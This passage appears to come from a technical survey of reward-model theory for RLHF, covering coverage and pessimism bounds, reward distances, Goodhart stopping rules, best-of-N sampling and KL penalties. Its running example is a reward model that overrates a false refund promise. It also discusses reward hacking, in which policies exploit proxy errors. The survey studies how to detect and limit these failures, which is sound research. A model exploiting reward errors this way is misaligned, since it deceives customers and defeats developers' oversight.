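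*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses a four-action example to show how little a test set can reveal. In a version for the customer-service assistant, a reply may promise a refund the company will not pay, and may contain an apology. The promise is worth −1 and the apology 0.1. The reward model has the right form, since it adds one learned number for each feature. Of 10,000 comparisons, 9,999 are between two replies that promise the refund, only one of which apologizes. The remaining comparison is between a reply that promises the refund and one that refuses it, neither with an apology.

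The analysis assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so they prefer one reply to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference in true reward. The person judging the odd comparison therefore prefers the false promise with probability 0.27. If that happens, standard maximum-likelihood fitting gives promises the highest value that the limit on the parameters allows. The reply with the highest learned reward is then a promise with an apology, whose true reward is 1.0 below that of the best reply.

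The fitted model predicts the common comparison almost perfectly, and a random held-out set of 1,000 comparisons has only about a 10 percent chance of containing the informative one. Zhu and colleagues prove that in this example, a policy that always takes the top-scoring reply loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The example is extreme because the informative pair appears only once, even as the dataset grows. If such pairs made up a fixed share of the dataset, more data would eventually correct the error.

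### Pessimism and its bound

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic algorithm. After fitting the reward, the algorithm builds a set of parameters that contains the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ. It then scores each policy by the lowest reward that any parameters in the set give it, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the lowest reward equals the fitted score minus the product of a statistical error and a coverage factor. The coverage factor is large when the comparisons contain little information about the reply's features. In the example, it is about 1 for the apology, which 9,999 comparisons test, and 100 for the promise. The last column below uses a statistical error of 0.024, which is the value for three parameters and δ = 0.05 when the theorem's constants are left out.

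| Reply | True reward | Fitted score | Coverage factor | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise with apology | −0.9 | 1.46 | 100 | −0.99 |
| Promise alone | −1.0 | 1.36 | 100 | −1.09 |
| Refusal alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal with apology | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.08 |

The general bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, has the form

$$\text{suboptimality} \;\le\; C\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\times\;(\text{coverage factor of the best policy}),$$

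where d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons and C an unspecified constant. If rewards lie between −M and M, the proof gives κ = 2 + e^(2M) + e^(−2M).

In the proof, the chosen policy's pessimistic score is at least as high as the best policy's, and its true reward is at least as high as its own pessimistic score. Its true reward can therefore fall short of the best policy's by at most the amount that the pessimistic score underrates the best policy. This bound does not depend on the chosen policy's own coverage, the unknown quantity that weakened the earlier bound. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve the bound's dependence on coverage, d and n by more than a constant factor.

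With 4,096 features, a million comparisons, perfect coverage and C = 1, the bound is 0.61 for rewards between −1 and 1, where a policy can lose at most 2. For rewards between −5 and 5, the bound is about 1,400, although a policy can lose at most 10. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward model is a neural network, and they see the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy as a practical substitute. Their bound for nonlinear rewards also includes an error that does not vanish as data accumulates.

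### What counts as coverage

The coverage factor depends on features rather than whole replies. No comparison in the example contains a refusal with an apology, yet the model scores that reply correctly because an apology has the same value in every reply. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a coefficient that captures this for general model classes. It is the largest factor by which any candidate's mean squared reward error can grow when replies come from the target policy instead of the policy that supplied the comparisons. The coefficient can be finite even if the target policy gives replies that never appear in the data.

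The same work proves that, under realizability, the KL divergence between the target and the learned model shrinks like this coefficient divided by n. The guarantee is about how well a language model reproduces a target distribution, whereas Zhu and colleagues aim for a high reward. A developer cannot calculate the coefficient because its definition includes the target policy.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) shows how demanding strict coverage is. It analyzes policy training, so its n is the number of prompts. Its theorem gives a number of prompts sufficient to identify the true reward's parameters exactly, provided the features of sampled replies vary enough in every direction. For a feature vector with 4,096 entries and length at most 1, a parameter vector of length at most 1, and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives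 more than 200 trillion prompts, even in the most favorable case, where the variation is equal in all directions.

Li and colleagues concede that strict coverage is "often not met" in practice. They assume instead that, as prompts accumulate, less and less of any new reply's features lies outside the directions already seen. The shortfall then has one term that falls like 1/√n and another, for incomplete optimization, that falls like T^(−1/8) after T steps of stochastic gradient ascent. Halving the second term takes 256 times as many steps. Practitioners can't use the theorem to accept or reject a reward model, because it assumes that the true reward of every training reply is available.

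### Which labels to buy

Some developers ask people for numerical ratings instead of comparisons. They can fit a reward model to each rating (a pointwise loss) or to the difference between two ratings for the same prompt (a pairwise loss). Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare the two losses on identical ratings. In their setting, a rating depends partly on the reply and partly on the prompt alone. For example, people may give lower ratings to every reply about a disputed charge. Taking differences cancels the prompt's effect, which is irrelevant to which reply is better.

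Suppose developers collect ratings between −5 and 5 for four replies to each of 10,000 prompts. The rating noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a million candidate models give scores between −1 and 1. With δ = 0.05, the pairwise bound on the mean squared error is 0.093. The pointwise bound is 0.078 plus twice the best candidate's squared error caused by prompt effects. The pairwise bound is lower when that squared error exceeds 0.0076.

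Comparing two upper bounds can mislead, as the long dispute over behavior cloning showed, but Lee and colleagues also construct a problem in which the pointwise loss fails and the pairwise loss succeeds. For linear reward models, neither loss is always better. Taking differences between ratings removes the bias, but the differences can be noisier than the ratings themselves if the features of competing replies are very similar.

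The result gives only indirect guidance on which data to buy, since it takes the ratings as given and does not compare their price or reliability with those of preference labels. It is still a reason to collect ratings for at least two replies per prompt, because the developer can then use either loss, while preference labels permit only the pairwise loss.

A bound can also help decide which items to label. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) consider a fixed set of recorded behavior with few reward labels. Their bound on the shortfall has one term that depends on the recordings and another that depends on the reward model's uncertainty in situations the optimal policy visits. New labels can reduce only the uncertainty term, so the most useful situations to label are the uncertain ones that the optimal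 policy visits.

Nobody knows that path in advance, so Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, approximates it with the current reward model. It labels uncertain situations from which the agent can reach situations that currently look valuable, then refits the model and repeats. In their experiments, SURE needed few labels to perform nearly as well as full labeling. The constants in the bound did not matter here, because the method only has to find the labels that reduce the uncertainty term most. In the refund example, the same reasoning would lead to collecting more comparisons between promises and refusals.

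### Distances between reward functions

Two rewards can differ at every step and still rank all policies identically. For example, one reward might give a delivery robot 1 point on arrival, while another gives the same point plus a bonus for moving closer and an equal penalty for moving away. The total of the bonuses and penalties over a route depends only on where the robot starts and ends. This kind of adjustment is called potential shaping. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the situation, s and s′ are the situations before and after the action, and γ discounts later rewards.

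Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) that ignores shaping. It converts each reward R to a standard form,

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr],$$

where a is the action and the capital letters are independent random draws from fixed distributions. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards and returns √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

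Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC bounds the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward. Training rarely finds an optimal policy, and Skalse and colleagues object that the bound does not cover other policies. They measure regret relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns, and show that under this definition EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret.

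Their own family of distances, STARC (standardized reward comparison), also removes differences that average out over random outcomes, such as paying 2 points for heads and nothing for tails instead of 1 point either way. One version replaces each reward with its average over next situations, subtracts the value of the current situation under some fixed policy, and adds the discounted value of the next one. It then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures the distance d between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that

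$$L\,d \;\le\; \text{worst-case relative regret} \;\le\; U\,d,$$

where the worst case covers every pair of policies in which the learned reward ranks the truly worse one at least as high. The constants L and U depend on the environment, so d alone does not give a guaranteed loss. Any other distance with bounds of both kinds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

When a reward model scores each reply once, standardizing means subtracting the average score for the prompt. In the earlier refund example, the model overrated a rare false promise. Weighting the three replies by their probabilities under the base policy gives a correlation-based distance of 0.55 between the learned and true rewards. Weighting them equally gives 0.91, which is larger than the distance between unrelated rewards. The problem shows up in this distance but not in the low average error, though calculating the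 distance requires the true reward of the false promise.

The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* accordingly recommends these distances for datasets that contain true rewards. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) describes benchmarking algorithms and evaluating learned rewards as the typical uses of EPIC, and makes it part of a training objective. None of these research uses sets a distance above which a developer should reject a reward model.

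EPIC draws situations independently, so it includes transitions that could never happen. Wulfe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards are inaccurate on these transitions. Their alternative, DARD, uses the environment's actual transitions, as STARC does, so both require a model of the environment.

Evidence on whether the distances predict performance is mixed. Gleave and colleagues found that EPIC predicted the return of policies trained on learned rewards, even in environments they had not used to fit those rewards. Skalse and colleagues report that STARC can track worst-case regret much more closely than EPIC and DARD, but *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls the improvement marginal.

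*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested EPIC on four methods that revise a reward function over several rounds of training. The rank correlation between distance from the reference reward and the rank of the benchmark score was −0.08 across ten robot manipulation tasks and +0.08 across four simulated movement tasks. This result does not contradict the theorems, because the distances were near those of random rewards, a range in which the theorems guarantee very little. But rejecting every distant reward would have discarded many that trained good policies.

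### Stopping before the true reward falls

A developer who cannot improve a reward model can instead optimize against it less. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate when to stop optimizing. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. The return is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, so the difference between the learned and true rewards is an angle, which is a STARC distance. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest. Inside the solid, this also raises the true reward if the angle is below 90 degrees. When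 the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose the angle between the learned and true rewards is at most 30 degrees, and the first face turns the path 50 degrees away from the learned reward. The path is then at most 80 degrees from the true reward, so the true return cannot fall. If the next face turns the path 70 degrees away from the learned reward, the angle to the true reward could be 100 degrees. The true return could then fall, so training should stop. But the angle could also be only 40 degrees, and stopping would then miss an improvement.

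The general rule is to stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in learned return}}{\text{distance moved}} \;<\; \sin\theta \times (\text{length of the learned reward vector}),$$

where θ is the largest possible angle. For 30 degrees, this means stopping when the learned return rises at less than half its initial rate. If that rate only falls during training, the rule selects the point on the path with the highest guaranteed true return.

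Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables with up to 512 situations. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of runs. Stopping by the rule prevented every such fall, but it lost on average between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. Since about four runs in five had no fall to prevent, a developer would want to use the rule only where a fall would be very harmful.

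The experimenters knew the angle between the two rewards because they had created both. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate it from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or from expert judgments of the true reward. If the estimate is too low, a policy trained with the stopping rule can do as badly as one trained without it.

Expert judgments are also subject to the coverage problem. If a small sample of replies in the refund example contained no false promise, the learned reward would agree perfectly with the experts' judgments, the estimated angle would be zero, and the rule would never stop training. With all three replies weighted equally, the angle is 131 degrees, so training a policy that starts by giving them equal probability would lower the true reward from the first step.

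### Errors in the model of the human

The preference bounds also assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices correctly. Suppose people follow the model except that they click the wrong button once in 100 comparisons, and the developer does not account for this. Even with unlimited data, the fitted reward gap between two replies would be 0.49 if the true gap were 0.5, but only 4.6 if the true gap were 10. Under the model, people almost never choose the worse reply at a gap of 10, so a few wrong clicks count as strong evidence that the replies are closer in quality.

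Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an adversary can construct small biases in behavior that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the reward error grows at most linearly with the error in the human model. This kind of guarantee requires that any substantial change in the reward noticeably change the probability of the choices people made. Choices between similar replies meet that condition, which is why wrong clicks do little harm at a gap of 0.5. The paper's experiments with simulated and human data supported the theory.

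This gives developers a reason to compare replies of similar quality and to study how people judge them. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrong assumptions about the human did far more harm than the human's irrationality. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is out of view. A learner that assumes the person is farsighted infers that the two rewards are about equally good. A learner that knows how far ahead the person looks avoids this mistake.

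### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Developers usually judge reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model prefers the same reply as people do. Accuracy ignores the size of the differences between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that small differences slow training down. With policy-gradient methods, which shift probability toward replies that score above average, the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

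$$(\text{variance of scores on the initial policy's replies})^{-1/3}.$$

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times as long. Rescaling all the scores does not help when they vary widely across replies the policy rarely gives but hardly at all across those it usually gives.

For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each reply, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of replies wrongly. The best reward model also depends on the policy, since the same scores may vary widely over one policy's replies and little over another's. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory, and in some cases training on a learned reward produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

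*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why a reward's accuracy can be misleading. In a simulation, one reply had a true reward of 1, another had 0.8, and the rest had −1. When the policy initially preferred the 0.8 reply, training on the true reward made it concentrate on that reply and stall. When that reply was wrongly scored −1, the policy moved directly to the best reply.

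Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable replies barely affect training. Coverage still matters, because the theorem applies only to a limited training time, and the permitted probability shrinks exponentially as that time grows. For an error of 0.8 and features of length 1, the theorem guarantees a policy within 0.01 of the one the true reward would produce only if the misjudged replies have a probability of at most about one in a million. A false promise with probability 0.01 is far above that limit. Doubling the training time lowers the limit to about 5 in 100 billion.

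They then trained four language models against 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A modified measure, which does not count ranking errors when all the dispreferred replies score below the policy's average, usually had a higher correlation, but it also stayed below 0.4. A correlation based on 13 reward models has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so small differences between the measures could be noise. The results do show that accuracy was a poor guide to choosing among these reward models.

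Policies trained with similarly accurate reward models can also turn out very differently. *R-Align* (2026) used each of two reward models with comparable results on three benchmarks to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward score rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, programming and instruction-following tests, while the one trained with the larger RRM-32B collapsed.

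*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models for training a family of reasoning models. It found that scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, followed reward-model quality overall, but a higher score did not always produce a better policy on the chat benchmark ArenaHard. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward-model score by making replies longer. With a 72-billion-parameter model, reply lengths were much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3 percent higher. A developer can look for this difference in a short pilot run by tracking reply length and an independent measure of quality alongside the reward-model score.

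## Choosing how many responses to sample

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the policy any further. It draws N responses to a prompt from the base policy, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it the most popular method that uses a verifier to choose among sampled responses. N is the only setting, and the theorems analyze the same procedure that developers run, so the theory is closer to practice here than it is for a trained policy.

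In the earlier refund example with three replies, the reward model wrongly gives its highest score to the false promise, which the base policy makes with probability 0.01. Best-of-N therefore returns the false promise whenever it appears among the N sampled replies.

| N | Chance of returning the false promise | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.684 | 0.676 |
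| 2 | 0.020 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.719 | 0.643 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.827 | 0.320 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.100 |

A second reply helps slightly, because a refusal usually beats a vague apology. After that, the score keeps rising while the true reward collapses.

### One term falls and the other rises

Huang and colleagues, who proved the lower bound of a quarter of √(coverage × squared error), also analyzed best-of-N. Let C be the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, ε the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses, and R the largest possible reward. Once N exceeds a constant times C log(R/ε),

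$$\text{suboptimality} \;\lesssim\; \frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} \;+\; \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term is the loss from not finding a good enough response. It can be bounded by comparing best-of-N with a procedure that has access to the comparison policy and approximates it by picking from the same N draws. If the comparison policy makes a response k times as likely as the base policy does, the procedure needs on the order of k draws to supply it reliably. It therefore has to give up on responses with k above about N/log(R/ε). These make up at most a fraction C log(R/ε)/N of the comparison policy's responses, and giving up on each one loses at most R. Best-of-N scores at least as well as this procedure because it takes the top score from the same draws.

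The second term comes from errors in the scores. Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the draws, so it makes no response, including a rare harmful one, more than N times as likely as the base policy does. Its coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error to √N·ε. Unlike in policy training, developers set the limit on this coefficient in advance, by choosing N.

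Suppose that R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.05, and leave out the unknown constant.

| N | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| 71 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 113 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.58 | 1.61 |

The bound's terms are equal near N = 71, and their sum is lowest near N = 113. No policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is vacuous below N = 46 and above N = 330. The best possible rate, √C·ε, is 0.16.

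A developer can learn from this that performance may peak and then fall as N grows, and that the peak comes at a larger N when the reward model is more accurate. Halving ε moves the balance point from 71 to 130 and lowers each term at that point from 0.42 to 0.28. But the calculation doesn't give the developer a value for N. If the hidden constant is 1.3, the bound is vacuous at every N. C is also hard to know, because it describes a policy that does well on the true reward, which is unknown. If a developer knew only that C was between 5 and 50, the balance point could be anywhere from 45 to 208. C and ε also vary from prompt to prompt.

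### When best-of-N is nearly optimal

The rise in the second term reflects a real limit of best-of-N, not just a weakness of the proof. Huang and colleagues show that for any N above a constant, best-of-N loses about √N·ε, up to logarithmic factors, on some problem with good coverage. They also show that for every choice of N, best-of-N loses on the order of ε^(2/3) on some problem of this kind, where the best possible rate is close to ε. ε^(2/3) is 2.7 times ε when ε = 0.05 and 10 times ε when ε = 0.001, so best-of-N wastes more of the reward model's accuracy as that accuracy improves.

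The guarantee is better when the comparison policy makes no single response much more likely than the base policy does. If the largest such ratio is C∞, the first term becomes R·e^(−N/C∞). If the base policy solves a math problem one time in ten, a policy that gives only the correct answers, in their original proportions, makes each ten times as likely, so C and C∞ are both 10. With N = 30 and ε = 0.05, the terms are then 0.05 and 0.27, and their sum is 0.32 instead of 1.27. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate on such problems. When rewards take many values, C∞ can be exponentially larger than C, in which case this guarantee is of little use.

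### Measured curves

Developers knew about the peak before they had a theorem for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences, optimized against the proxies, and recorded the gold score. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed

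$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}},$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and α and β are fitted constants. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to N = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a slightly different formula, with log d in place of the second d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

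Larger proxies and more training comparisons raised the peak, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed only slightly better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, and therefore at almost the same N.

The fitted curve falls much more gently than the worst case. If the gold score peaks at N = 100, the formula implies that 74 percent of the gain remains at N = 10,000, while √N·ε grows tenfold. But the curve averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave like the refund example.

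Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by treating the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws is about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then for a policy with KL divergence at most K,

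$$\text{gain over the base policy} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The theory suggests letting K grow like log(pM), so the right N increases with the amount of preference data. It does not give a number, because p is an idealization that nobody has measured.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M), the peak gain rose almost linearly with √log M. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost as well. Returns diminish quickly under either fit, since √log M grows by only 40 percent over this 500-fold increase in data. Aouad and colleagues chose N by trying values up to 8,192 and keeping the one with the highest gold reward, rather than taking it from their theorem.

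### Separating caution from computation

Raising N in best-of-N finds better responses but also gives the reward model's errors more influence. InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, controls the second effect with a separate setting, β:

1. Draw N responses from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these responses equals 1.
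3. Give each response the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β), the factor by which its probability should change.
4. Go through N draws in turn, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (R − λ)/β.
5. Return the first response that passes. If none does, return one more draw from the base policy.

In the refund example with β = 0.2 and a very large N, the cutoff is 0.484. The weights are 1.08 for the refusal, 0.08 for the vague apology and 2.08 for the false promise. The algorithm therefore makes the false promise 2.1 percent of the time, whereas best-of-N always makes it at that N. The algorithm's average true reward is 0.686, the same as for best-of-2.

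These weights maximize the average score minus β/2 times the χ² divergence from the base policy, a penalty that developers can also apply in training. For N above roughly R/β, up to a logarithmic factor, Huang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{suboptimality} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon \;+\; \beta C \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The first term accounts for how much the reward model may underrate the comparison policy, and the second accounts for the penalty on that policy. The third limits how much the algorithm can gain by exploiting the reward model's errors. If the algorithm's output has coverage coefficient k, the reward model can overrate it by at most √k·ε, while the penalty subtracts about βk/2. The difference is at most ε²/(2β) for any k.

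None of the three terms contains N, so the guarantee does not weaken as N grows. Once there are enough draws to sample accurately from the weighted distribution, more draws only improve the accuracy. Performance that starts out better than the guarantee can still decline, but it cannot fall below the guarantee.

Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √C·ε, which is the best possible rate. In the numerical example, they add up to 0.47, compared with 0.80 for best-of-N, again omitting constants. The right β, like the right N, depends on the unknown C and ε, so a developer still has to tune it. But no choice of N gives best-of-N this rate in general, even when C and ε are known.

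### Experiments on math and chemistry questions

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on grade-school math (GSM8K), competition math (MATH), and college math and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark. They used four reward models and several small base policies, and drew about 20,000 responses to each prompt. Best-of-N used N = 8,192, and InferenceTimePessimism used the best β they found. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy Mistral-7B.

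| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −12.1 | +4.2 | −20.1 | +10.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +22.5 | +25.4 | +47.5 | +46.2 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +58.3 | +57.3 | +133.1 | +129.6 |
| Armo-RM (8B) | +63.7 | +53.2 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

Best-of-N made the policy worse than no selection with the weakest reward model, but with the strongest it was clearly better than pessimism on GSM8K. Across four base policies, pessimism did better in 20 of 22 comparisons with the two smaller reward models, and best-of-N in 14 of 22 with the two larger ones, though many of the differences are within the standard errors. The comparison also favors pessimism, because the researchers tuned β but fixed N at a very large value. They report that the two methods perform similarly when N is well chosen.

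The theory predicts that similarity, because best-of-N is nearly optimal when answers are either right or wrong, as they are here. It does not predict that best-of-N would win. In Huang and colleagues' plot of Armo-RM's scores for one GSM8K problem, the highest-scoring answer is right. When that happens, best-of-N always succeeds once N is large enough, and caution can only reduce accuracy. But a reward model like this can have the same root-mean-square error ε as one that overrates wrong answers. A smaller test on open-ended chat prompts was too noisy to show which method was better.

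Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, raised N from 1 to 1,024 on similar tasks and found that best-of-N eventually lost accuracy, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Their method adjusts to the top scores for each prompt, selecting almost as aggressively as best-of-N when high scores are rare and more cautiously when many responses score near the maximum. It reached higher true rewards than InferenceTimePessimism without best-of-N's later decline, but it adds settings that need validation, and its estimate of the score distribution can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

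### Average reward or win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average reward is often the wrong measure, because people usually compare responses instead of giving them numerical rewards. They use the win rate, the probability that the returned response is better than a fresh draw from the base policy, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error as the share of pairs it ranks wrongly. By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier proof of suboptimality relied on rare responses with unusually high rewards, which hardly affect the win rate.

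Best-of-N can still get worse as N grows, so Sriraman and Block propose picking a response at random from the top-scoring 1/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, the response comes from the top 100. No response becomes more than about M times as likely, however large N is. In the refund example, the method makes the false promise about 10 percent of the time for any large N. The developer still has to choose M, and the work is purely theoretical.

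Which analysis applies depends on how much harm different mistakes do. In a win rate, a false promise and a slightly clumsy refusal each count as one loss, but a company that has to honor its promises cares about the size of the loss.

### Exact and inexact checkers

If a program checks answers exactly, ε is zero and the second term disappears. More samples can then only help, so the choice of N depends on how much compute is available. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) counts an attempt as correct only if the proof-checking language Lean accepts it and it proves the original statement. The model solved 93.03 percent of the MiniF2F benchmark with up to 2,048 attempts per problem, while an earlier open model solved 92.2 percent with up to 8,192. *VerifiAgent* (2025) cites a broader finding that the chance of at least one correct answer grows log-linearly with the number of samples.

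Unit tests are less reliable, since a wrong program can pass them. Suppose a model writes a correct program 10 percent of the time and a wrong one that passes the tests 5 percent of the time. Sampling until something passes gives a correct program two times out of three, and a larger N does not improve that rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites work showing that such false positives limit accuracy and that the best number of attempts is often small. Its own method involves measuring the checker's errors before choosing how much to rely on the checker.

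Learned verifiers can be only slightly better than choosing a response at random. In *LeanPRM* (2026), a verifier picked a correct proof from 16 natural-language proofs 35.9 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for random choice. A second verifier, trained with the same recipe on older data, reached 33.2 percent. It accepted about 79 percent of all proofs, although only 30 percent were correct.

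Softer selection rules do not reliably fix the problem. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested one such rule on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Instead of always taking the highest-scoring of 75 candidates, the rule chose among them at random, favoring those with high scores. This helped only modestly, and no single degree of randomness was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) constructs a case in which majority voting picks mediocre answers, even when the reward model is accurate, because they are more common than the best one.

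### Setting N with held-out tests

In published work, researchers choose N, the number of responses to sample, by measurement, and use theory mainly to know what shape of curve to look for. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the expected true reward has at most one peak as N grows. Its HedgeTune algorithm finds that peak numerically, but must first be calibrated once on responses with known true rewards.

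A developer can trace the whole curve from one pool of responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues drew a large pool for each prompt and calculated the average result over all subsets of size N, as did Aouad and colleagues. The developer needs true rewards mainly for the responses that best-of-N is likely to return. With a pool of 1,000 and N = 100, best-of-N returns one of the 50 highest-scoring responses more than 99 percent of the time, so human judges can skip most of the pool when N is large.

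Picking the best N after seeing the results makes the chosen N look slightly better than it is. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) addresses this kind of problem with guarantees for an entire curve instead of a single score. A simpler correction uses the log|Π| term from the classical bounds. Trying every power of two from 1 to 8,192 gives only 14 candidates, so the margin of error for the earlier test set of 4,096 prompts grows from 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points. This guarantee needs no estimate of C or ε, but it holds only for prompts from the same distribution as the test set.

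## Choosing a penalty for leaving the base policy

Best-of-N cannot make a response more than N times as likely as it is under the base policy. Training a policy against a reward model has no such built-in limit, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective for a trained policy π and a base policy π₀:

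$$\text{average reward-model score} \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The KL divergence here is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained policy's responses. Training code usually spreads this penalty over the tokens and adds the reward-model score at the end of the response. The developer must choose β and could also replace KL with another divergence or measure the divergence on something other than actions.

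### How much of a proxy gain is real

Designers usually pick a reward because it correlates with what they want under ordinary behavior. Among human drivers, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when researchers trained simulated autonomous cars to raise the average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

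Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe such a reward by its correlation r with the true reward, measured over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. They prove that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations of the respective reward, and χ² is the divergence of the trained policy from the base policy.

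The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the trained policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². The rest of the proxy gain must come from the true reward.

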